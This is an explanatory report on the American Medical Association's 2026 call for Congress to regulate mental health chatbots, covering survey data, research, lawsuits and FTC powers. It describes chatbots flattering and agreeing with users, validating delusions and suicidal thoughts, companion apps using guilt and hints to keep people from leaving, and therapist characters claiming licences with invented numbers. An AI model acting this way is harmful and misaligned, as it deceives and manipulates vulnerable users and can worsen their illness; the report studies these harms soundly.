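# The American Medical Association's call for Congress to regulate mental health chatbots

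## What the AMA asked Congress to do

On 22 April 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of physicians in the United States, asked Congress to regulate the artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots that people use for mental health support. John Whyte, a physician and the AMA's chief executive, made the request in letters to the co-chairs of the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus and two House groups, the Congressional Digital Health Caucus and the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. He wanted federal rules on what chatbots disclose about themselves, on diagnosis and treatment, on the handling of suicide risk, on safety monitoring, on advertising and on privacy.

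The AMA lobbies for physicians and brings together more than 190 state and specialty medical societies. It cannot regulate software. Its members provide some of the care that a chatbot might replace, so the organisation has a professional interest in how the law distinguishes information from treatment. In its documents, the AMA uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", to stress that the tools assist clinicians.

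A congressional caucus is an informal group of members who share an interest. It can arrange briefings, circulate proposals and gather supporters for a bill, but it cannot amend a bill or vote to send one to the floor, as a committee can. Some press reports confused the two. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, began its report by describing the recipients as the chairs of three congressional committees, which makes the letters sound closer to legislation than they were. Any of the co-chairs could introduce a bill in their own name, but a committee would then have to take it up.

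Two subcommittees of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had already held hearings on the subject in 2025. The health subcommittee took testimony on AI in health care on 3 September, and the oversight subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots and mental health on 18 November. According to MedCity News' *AMA Calls on Congress to Improve Safeguards for AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026), Whyte's letters cited three concerns from the 2025 hearings: emotional dependency on AI systems, distortion of a user's sense of reality over long conversations, and the lack of consistent safety protocols. All three concerns arose from reports of young people who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots.

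Whyte wrote that many patients cannot find or afford treatment, and that well-designed tools could give them sound information, help identify problems early, connect them with clinical services and relieve staff shortages. He did not ask Congress to keep chatbots out of mental health care. At the September hearing, the American Psychological Association (2025) had also acknowledged that AI could expand access to treatment, especially in behavioural health. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) cites an AMA survey in which 72% of physicians reported using AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier.

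### The chatbots at issue

People use three kinds of chatbot for mental health support. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on any topic. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, notes that people widely use them for mental health support although their makers did not design them for it. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, simulate a friend, partner or fictional character and are meant to sustain a personal relationship with the user. Developers designed purpose-built chatbots, such as Wysa, Ash and Therabot, for mental health support. Psychiatrist Marlynn Wei also divided the field into three categories in testimony at the November hearing. Wei (2025) defined chatbots broadly, as systems that simulate human-like conversation through text or voice. In this report, "mental health chatbot" means any chatbot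 that someone uses for mental health support.

Most of these products run on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by having the model predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous quantity of text and adjusting them after each error. They then train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its replies, so that it favours answers people rate highly. When a user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, along with developer instructions that the user normally does not see. The model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Nobody writes the reply in advance, and the same message can produce different replies on different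 days. Some purpose-built chatbots instead select from sentences that staff wrote beforehand, which makes them sound stiff.

The AMA's complaint about existing law is that regulators wrote their frameworks for products that have a stated use and stay the same after approval. A language-model chatbot can move from small talk to something close to therapy within one session, without anyone switching its mode.

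### The requests

Henry's *AI chatbots and mental health*, published by the AMA's own news service, gives the fullest list and covers the letters under four headings. The AMA's press announcement used five, with oversight as a separate heading.

The AMA asked Congress to require chatbots to clearly disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to disclose whether any human oversees the conversation. Chatbots would not be allowed to present themselves as licensed clinicians or claim to offer equivalent services. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would decide whether developers had met the standard and could penalise those who had not.

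The most consequential request in the letters is for a law barring chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, for example by telling a user that he has depression or by recommending a medication. The AMA also wants Congress to direct federal agencies to write a new framework that explicitly covers generative AI and sets stricter requirements for riskier products. Part of that work would fall to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, including software intended to diagnose or treat disease, but not low-risk "general wellness" products. Companies can keep a product in the wellness category by stating that it has no medical purpose. Whyte wants regulators to look at what the technology does rather than rely on marketing claims or a simple disclaimer. *AMA calls for regulatory crackdown on chatbots, wellness AI* (Aguilar, 2026) describes this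 as the most provocative of the requests.

It is less clear how strict the boundary would be. In Henry's account, Congress would prohibit diagnosis and treatment by chatbots outright. The announcement adds the condition "without appropriate regulatory review", which would turn the prohibition into a licensing rule under which a developer could offer treatment after the FDA had examined the product. Healthcare Dive and Medical Economics both understood the letters to include this condition. The difference matters for makers of purpose-built chatbots, who might be willing to go through review but could do nothing about a flat ban.

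The AMA also asked Congress to require chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm in a conversation and immediately refer the user to a suicide prevention hotline or medical care. The announcement also mentions de-escalating language. Products that affect children and adolescents would face closer scrutiny, including age-appropriate testing.

Under the AMA's proposal, developers would have to monitor the safety of their chatbots after release and send regulators adverse event reports, which are notices that a product may have caused or contributed to harm. According to TechTarget's *AMA urges greater oversight of AI mental health chatbots*, developers would also have to monitor the chatbots' performance and the components that other companies supply.

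In Henry's list, the AMA asks Congress to "strongly discourage" advertisements in mental health chatbots and to prohibit only those that target minors or appear in chatbots engaging with minors. This is milder than the call for a ban that MedCity News reported. Any permitted advertisement would need a label that a reasonable person could not miss. Sponsors could not influence the chatbots' replies, and operators could not pass information to outside tracking and advertising companies.

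The AMA asked for privacy protections because many users treat these conversations as confidential, while companies may store them. It called for limits on collecting and retaining sensitive information, clear consent to its use, a way for users to actually delete their conversation history, and protection against leaks, including through the chatbot's own replies. It also asked for safeguards on chatbots that can act across a user's other accounts, such as email or a calendar, so that they cannot widen their own access without the user's express approval.

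### Which chatbots the rules would reach

It is unclear whether all of these rules would apply to the same products, because the wording differs between requests and between accounts of the letters.

| Request | Chatbots it would cover | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the user is talking to AI | AI chatbots, with no further limit | Henry |
| Disclosure that the user is talking to AI | Chatbots that use AI for mental health support | TechTarget |
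| Crisis detection and referral | All chatbots | Henry |
| Safety and performance monitoring | Any healthcare-focused chatbot | TechTarget |
| Advertising discouraged | Chatbots offering mental health support | Henry |
| Advertising prohibited | Any chatbot engaging with a minor | Henry |
| Privacy by design | Chatbots that people could reasonably use for mental health support | Henry |

Read literally, the crisis detection rule would apply to an airline's customer service chatbot. But the monitoring rule may be too narrow. If "healthcare-focused" describes how a company presents its product, the rule would cover Wysa but might miss ChatGPT, where far more conversations about mental health probably happen. The Jerusalem Post interpreted the limit on diagnosis as aimed at general-purpose chatbots in particular, which is possible, but the AMA doesn't state this in its summaries.

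The privacy request has the broadest workable test for which chatbots to cover, since it depends on how people could reasonably use a chatbot rather than what its maker intended. Research on everyday use gives some support to such a test. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* reports that language models regularly function as mental health tools, and that this complicates the idea of "intended use" on which device law rests. But the test would cover almost any fluent chatbot, and Congress would have to decide whether a general-purpose chatbot must meet every requirement at all times or only once a conversation turns to the user's mental health.

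### How many people use chatbots for mental health

The best figures on young people come from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) in *JAMA Pediatrics*, which reports a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. In the survey, 19.2% had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice, equivalent to about 8.2 million people. About as many (19.8%) had received counselling from a mental health professional. The chatbot question was about advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), so it covered everyday distress as well as illness. A similar RAND survey a year earlier put the share using chatbots this way at 13.1%.

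Among the users, 42.8% sought such advice at least monthly and 63.3% had told nobody about it. Both percentages are based on roughly 190 respondents, so they could easily be off by several points. Most (91.7%) rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, but RAND's researchers cautioned that this rating may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users (sycophancy) and may be a poor measure of the advice's quality.

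The survey suggests that some of these users have access to care. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of having used a chatbot for mental health advice were 1.89 times as high among people who had discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months as among those who had not. Perhaps people in distress look for help wherever they can find it. A survey at a single point in time cannot show whether people used the chatbot before seeing the physician, afterward, or in place of further visits.

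The main source for adults is a poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, which interviewed 1,343 people between 24 February and 2 March 2026. Sixteen percent had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29 and 8% among those 50 and over. It was 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among insured adults, although the uninsured are also younger on average.

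TechTarget's report on the AMA letters called it alarming that 58% of people in the KFF poll who had used AI for mental health did not follow up with a provider. The figure is correct, since KFF found that 42% of this group later saw a mental health professional. It is easy to confuse with the share of physical health users who did follow up, which is also 58%. Only 234 respondents had used AI for mental health, and KFF gives a margin of error of 8 percentage points for them, so the true share who did not follow up could be anywhere from half to two-thirds. Not everyone in the group needed a clinician. Many had looked up symptoms, compared treatments or asked for ways to cope, and the poll does not separate them from people who were seriously ill and went without care.

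KFF also asked why people used AI for health, which bears more directly on the AMA's argument about access. Of everyone who had used AI for physical or mental health, 65% said wanting quick information was a major reason, 19% cited the cost of seeing a provider, and 18% cited not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment. Among users under 30, the share citing the lack of a provider or appointment was 38%. Convenience is by far the most common motive, but chatbots fill a gap in the health system for a sizeable minority of young users, who would lose some of that help if a rule made chatbots less useful.

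The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found lower numbers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026, about half used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support. The difference between Pew's 10% and KFF's 16% is probably due to wording, because KFF also counted people who only looked up a condition. When KFF asked whether people had talked through personal concerns with AI, as with a companion, 9% said they had. Use also varies widely with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those 65 and over. Among teenagers aged 13 to 17, whom Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed in autumn 2025, the share was 12%.

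Gottfried and colleagues also found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, while about one in ten or fewer used Character.AI. These figures cover use for any purpose, but they suggest that federal rules limited to purpose-built or companion chatbots would leave out the product people are most likely to use already.

### What the public thinks

More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for emotional support than think they help. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). For depression, 36% said chatbots do more to hurt the people who use them for support, and 17% said they do more to help. The figures were 39% and 19% for loneliness, and 29% and 22% for stress. About three in ten were unsure in each case. Asian adults were the exception, with 37% seeing more help than harm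 for loneliness and 25% seeing more harm than help, though Pew interviewed only English speakers in that group.

Young adults use chatbots the most but are among the most critical of them, with 49% of those under 30 saying chatbots did more harm than good for lonely people. People who have used AI for their own mental health view it more favorably. In KFF's poll, 62% of them trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable mental health information, compared with 16% of those who had not used it that way. Among those who had, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied with the replies. Opinion polls cannot establish whether chatbots hurt anyone, and someone who is satisfied with a reply may still have received bad advice.

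The public worries about AI but also doubts that the government can regulate it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans (74% to 61%). About six in ten adults also lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The AMA is therefore asking the government to restrain companies when most adults lack confidence in either to handle AI well.

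Whyte repeated the April requests in six points in *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can't wait*, published in June 2026, the same week as the *JAMA Pediatrics* survey. He gave more detail on diagnosis this time, writing that a chatbot should not even suggest that a user has a condition such as anxiety, and that a tool that crosses into diagnosis or treatment should meet the same standards as any medical device, including FDA review. He asked for crisis detection in "any chatbot used for mental health support", which is narrower than the "all chatbots" in Henry's summary. He also asked developers to avoid designs that deepen a user's emotional dependency.

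## How chatbot conversations can harm people in distress

The AMA warned Congress that chatbots can foster emotional dependency, distort users' sense of reality, spread misinformation and encourage self-harm. Much of this probably happens because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Researchers have good experimental evidence of that tendency, but much weaker evidence of how often it leads to serious illness or death.

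### Why chatbots agree with their users

Sycophancy comes largely from the stage of training in which developers use people's ratings to improve a model's replies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, outlines the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Typically, raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each reply a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer reply A to reply B:

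P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two replies have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to choose either one. If reply A scores one point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time. Finally, developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores.

The score cannot distinguish a reply that raters liked because it was right from one they liked because it agreed with them. If raters even slightly prefer agreement, the reward model scores it higher, and many rounds of training can make the chatbot habitually agree with users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users so heavily. The company later attributed the flattery partly to the extra weight it had given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

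*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deception and self-harm, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

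These rates exclude replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. The typical model took a clear side in only about 885 of its 3,027 replies to the advice requests, so a chatbot that mostly stayed neutral could still have a high endorsement rate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set to agree or disagree with them. After eight exchanges, those with the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those with the other version, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The imagined disputes produced larger effects. When participants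 wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings, or wants users to come back, therefore has little commercial reason to make it less agreeable.

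The experiments had no neutral version, so they cannot separate the effect of approval from that of disapproval. They also measured intentions immediately afterwards, in members of the public with ordinary quarrels rather than in people with a mental illness. Cheng and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family. Newer models have since surpassed these, and the rates may be different for the chatbots people use in December 2026.

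### Delusions and despair in long conversations

People in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours a day over several weeks. The length of a conversation matters because each reply depends on the earlier messages. If a user writes that his neighbours are watching him and the chatbot first treats this as plausible, its later replies are more likely to accept the premise too. After several hundred messages, little in the conversation may contradict the belief, and a memory feature can carry the belief into the next conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

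In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) hypothesise a delusional feedback loop, in which a chatbot's replies confirm a vulnerable person's distorted belief and repeated conversations strengthen it. Journalists and some clinicians use the looser term "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs that a person holds despite contrary evidence.

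Chatbots could deepen despair in a similar way. When a patient says that his family would be better off without him, a therapist will usually acknowledge the pain and then question the belief. A chatbot that strongly tends to affirm its users may acknowledge the pain without questioning the belief. This is an inference from research on sycophancy, since researchers could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that agrees with them.

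Clinicians have described patients whose illness seemed to follow such a course. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a report by Pierre and colleagues (2025) about a 26-year-old woman who, after about two sleepless nights talking with GPT-4o, came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative. The chatbot told her she was not crazy. She needed hospital treatment and antipsychotic medication, and her symptoms returned after she stopped the medication but kept using AI. She also had a history of depression and anxiety and was taking stimulants, which, like sleep loss, can bring on psychosis on their own.

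Palaniyappan and colleagues (2026) describe a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis whose tablets appeared not to work. He spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah, whose replies supported his fear that all chemicals are poisons. He was not taking his medication as prescribed. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him reconnect with other people. Missed medication is enough to explain why he stayed ill, which makes the path to harm easier to follow here, but he might have refused the medication even without the chatbot.

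Two larger studies also suggest that chatbots can harm people in distress. Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a large psychiatric service and found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have made their condition worse. Delusions were the most common problem; others included self-harm, eating disorders and mania. Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from people who had gone through delusional episodes, mostly while using GPT-4o. One of these people had died by suicide. The messages contained persistent flattery, false statements that the chatbot was sentient, and inconsistent replies to suicidal or violent thoughts.

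Abesadze and colleagues present 35 publications as 35 cases, but some are reviews or opinion pieces that describe no new patient.

False information from a chatbot can cause harm without a long conversation. In another report that Abesadze and colleagues include, a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting a chatbot, and developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. A chatbot's errors read as fluently as its correct statements. Sycophancy adds to the danger when the user's question already contains the mistake.

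### Dependency and loneliness

Users are emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they feel they need it and become distressed without it. Companies that sell subscriptions or advertising earn more when people stay longer, which gives the companies a motive to encourage this dependence.

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person, which gives the app a chance to respond before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps reacted. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies pressed the user to stay, for example by suggesting that he was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%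 and Character.AI at 26.5%. The behaviour is avoidable, since Flourish, a mental wellness app, produced no such replies.

The same researchers tested these tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study and then said goodbye. They stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a polite farewell from the chatbot, and 98 seconds after a message hinting that it had one more thing to tell them. Four other tactics, including guilt and pretending to physically restrain the user, added between 26 and 47 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people continued, but enjoyment did not. The experiment shows that a chatbot's wording can keep people in a conversation they have decided to leave, though staying another minute or so at the end of one paid session is far from dependency. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon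 the app, so companies have some commercial reason to drop them.

Companion chatbots can also make people less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared people who spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale among the 54 people who knowingly talked to a chatbot, and by about the same amount among the 46 who talked to a person. YouTube had no clear effect, and the people who did nothing felt lonelier. In another of the paper's experiments, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, which reduced loneliness consistently over the week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from dying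 by suicide.

These findings are compatible with the worry about dependency. The chatbot in the week-long study remembered earlier conversations and sent a message if the user had been silent for two minutes. Both features could prolong use as well as comfort people. A lonely person may return every evening because each session brings relief, and a week is too short to find out what they give up by doing so.

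*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week study of 981 adults by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day. By the end, they were slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

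People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less social, after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness could have led to heavier use. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people used voice or text, and these had mixed effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, although this advantage faded with heavy use. Among heavy users, discussing impersonal topics was associated with greater dependence. If that result holds up, rules that cover only companion chatbots would miss some of the people at risk.

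A year is a more realistic period for studying dependency. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were using chatbots intensively at the second survey reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person. Heavy use at the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for later use and initial well-being. The link therefore depends on answers people gave at the same time, which cannot establish whether their chatbot use, social lives or well-being changed first. Almost two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

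### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February at 14, after months of talking to the company's chatbots. Garcia alleged that the company had designed its product to draw children into intense and sometimes sexualised relationships, that her son had withdrawn from ordinary life, and that the chatbot had failed to direct him to help when he wrote about suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

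Character Technologies expressed its condolences, pointed to safety features it had added and argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury has decided whether the chatbot caused the death. That October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI was bankrupt after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious revenue problems.

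Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that he began using ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They say it validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from telling his family and gave him information that helped him plan his death. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market with features that fostered attachment.

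OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In November 2025 it responded that Adam had been at risk before he used the product, that he had bypassed its safeguards in violation of the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be accurate. If so, ChatGPT repeatedly referred him to help while continuing the discussion, and the court would have to decide whether that was enough.

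Many other families have since sued. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

The newer complaints involve adults as well as teenagers, and Google as well as OpenAI. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple say Gemini, on a school laptop, drew their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide.

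Eight state attorneys general also announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which share the same lawyers. The complaints are better read as one set of allegations than as eight independent investigations. A complaint gives only one side's account, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over full conversation logs and internal documents, which researchers seldom see.

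### The 2025 hearings

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified on 16 September 2025 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. A mother from Texas spoke anonymously about a son who had harmed himself after using Character.AI. The senators also heard from the American Psychological Association and Common Sense Media, a non-profit group that studies children's use of technology. Raine told them that ChatGPT had begun as a homework aid and ended up coaching his son towards suicide. The same day, OpenAI announced plans to estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to teenagers.

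On 18 November, the House oversight subcommittee heard from Marlynn Wei; John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston; and Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford HAI. They discussed the risks and benefits from a clinical perspective, and what companies can do with intimate conversations. Neither hearing could establish how common serious harm is, because nobody has counted the cases.

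### Why case reports cannot give a rate

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) systematically collected 71 news articles about 36 separate cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 reports that gave enough detail, and psychiatric hospitalisation in 12. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61, and only one used police or medical records.

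Chung and colleagues describe the 61 as cases, but they had only 36 cases, so the percentages must count articles. A death reported in ten newspapers therefore counts ten times as much as a death reported in one. The researchers also searched for words such as "suicide" and "psychosis", and editors have little reason to run a story about a chatbot conversation that went well. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their figures describe the coverage and cannot measure the risk to users.

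Calculating a rate of harm also requires knowing how many people use chatbots. About 8.2 million Americans aged 12 to 21 use them for mental health advice, according to an estimate in the *JAMA Pediatrics* survey. Roughly 10 in every 100,000 people of that age die by suicide each year. If these users were at average risk and chatbots had no effect, about 820 of them would still die by suicide in a year, and some would leave behind conversations about it. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, there would be about 80 more deaths, and if they lowered it by a tenth, about 80 fewer. News stories about individual deaths could be the same in all three cases, so they can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk.

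Heavy users may also have been unwell before they started. Someone who sleeps badly, has fallen out with his friends or is entering a manic episode has more hours to fill and fewer people to talk to, so illness can cause heavy use as easily as result from it. The 38 patients that Olsen and colleagues found were already in psychiatric care. That number probably undercounts patients with chatbot-related problems, since clinicians do not always ask about chatbots or record the answer. But it could also include people whose delusions were merely about a chatbot, as other patients' delusions have been about radio and television.

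To estimate the effect, researchers would have to measure people's mental health before they start using chatbots, follow similar people who don't use them, and take the outcomes from medical records. A randomized trial would be more convincing, but a trial measuring suicide would be too large to run, even if it were ethical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase from a rate of 10 in 100,000, it would need about 16 million people in each group for a year, which is roughly twice the estimated number of young users.

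Trials can measure more common outcomes, such as depressive symptoms, sleep and time spent with other people, and can test one feature at a time. For a random sample of users, a company could switch off memory, interrupt very long sessions or provide a less agreeable model, then compare the groups over several months. Technology companies already run similar experiments to find out what keeps people using a product. The Congressional Research Service notes that most of what is known about chatbot interactions comes from short studies or company disclosures, and suggests that Congress consider funding longer studies. Researchers would still need companies to share usage data and users to agree to have it linked to their health records.

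## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

The AMA's transparency requests are meant to correct the mistaken beliefs that the user is talking to a person and that the chatbot is a qualified clinician. People do make both mistakes, and the FTC already has some power over companies that cause them. But many people who become attached to a chatbot know that it is software, and there is little evidence that reminding them protects them.

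Henry reports that the notice would have to be clear and meaningful, but her summary does not specify its wording, position or frequency. The Congressional Research Service lists these details among the choices Congress would have to make, and warns that if each company designs its own label, users may be confused and enforcement will be harder. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system.

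The AMA's request for a statement about human oversight is vaguer. Henry refers to oversight by any human, while Medical Economics refers to oversight by a clinician. The difference matters because companies have people review conversations for many reasons. OpenAI said in August 2025 that staff review some ChatGPT conversations in which a user appears to be planning to hurt someone else. Under Henry's wording, ChatGPT could truthfully tell a suicidal user that there is human oversight, even if nobody will read that user's messages. To be useful, the notice would have to state who reads the conversations, how soon, and whether they can step in.

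### What the FTC can already do

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that would affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. When a company aims a product at a particular group, such as children or people who are ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the statement or omission. An advertisement that is misleading as a whole is still deceptive if it includes a disclaimer in small print.

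A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh the injury. This could cover a chatbot that harms people through its design without deceiving them. Unfairness would be harder to prove than deception because the FTC would need evidence of injury, and the evidence on chatbots is mostly case reports.

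The FTC has already used its power to act against deceptive practices against DoNotPay, which advertised its software as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. In a settlement finalised in 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. The same reasoning would apply to a company that advertised a robot therapist.

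The existing power has gaps, however. The FTC usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5. It first obtains an order against the company, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the main way the FTC had won refunds for consumers directly in court. A company that says nothing about human oversight has probably not deceived anyone, unless something else in the product implies that a clinician is watching.

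Medical Economics describes the AMA as relying on the FTC's existing power, but in its announcement the AMA asks Congress to "empower" regulators. If Congress only restated the existing ban, little would change. A new statute would add the most if it allowed penalties for a first violation and made the notice compulsory, so that the FTC would only have to show that the notice was missing. It could also make companies responsible for what their chatbots claim about themselves, including characters that users have created. Without such a rule, a company might argue that the user invented the claim.

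As Henry describes it, the request would bar a chatbot from claiming the same capabilities as a licensed clinician, even if a good trial had shown that it matched one at some task. That may go too far, because courts give truthful advertising some protection under the First Amendment. A rule like the one in the DoNotPay settlement, which bars the comparison only when the company lacks evidence for it, would be easier to defend.

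In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information on how they test for harm to children, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell users and parents about the chatbots' capabilities and risks. The FTC can study an industry this way without accusing anyone of breaking the law, although it can use what it learns in later cases. The Congressional Research Service described the inquiry in August 2026 and mentioned no findings. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

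### Chatbots that claim a licence

In April 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that therapist characters that users had created on Instagram with Meta's tools claimed to be licensed. When the reporter asked for details, the characters gave invented licence numbers and qualifications. That June the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC and state authorities to investigate Meta and Character.AI over similar characters. The federation had built a test chatbot and instructed it that it was not licensed, but the chatbot still claimed to be. In August the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI.

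These false claims follow from the way language models predict text, and no employee has to decide to deceive the user. If a model's instructions describe a caring therapist and the user asks whether the therapist is licensed, the likely answer is yes, because real therapists nearly always say so. The model can produce a licence number just as easily, since it is only a string of digits in the right format.

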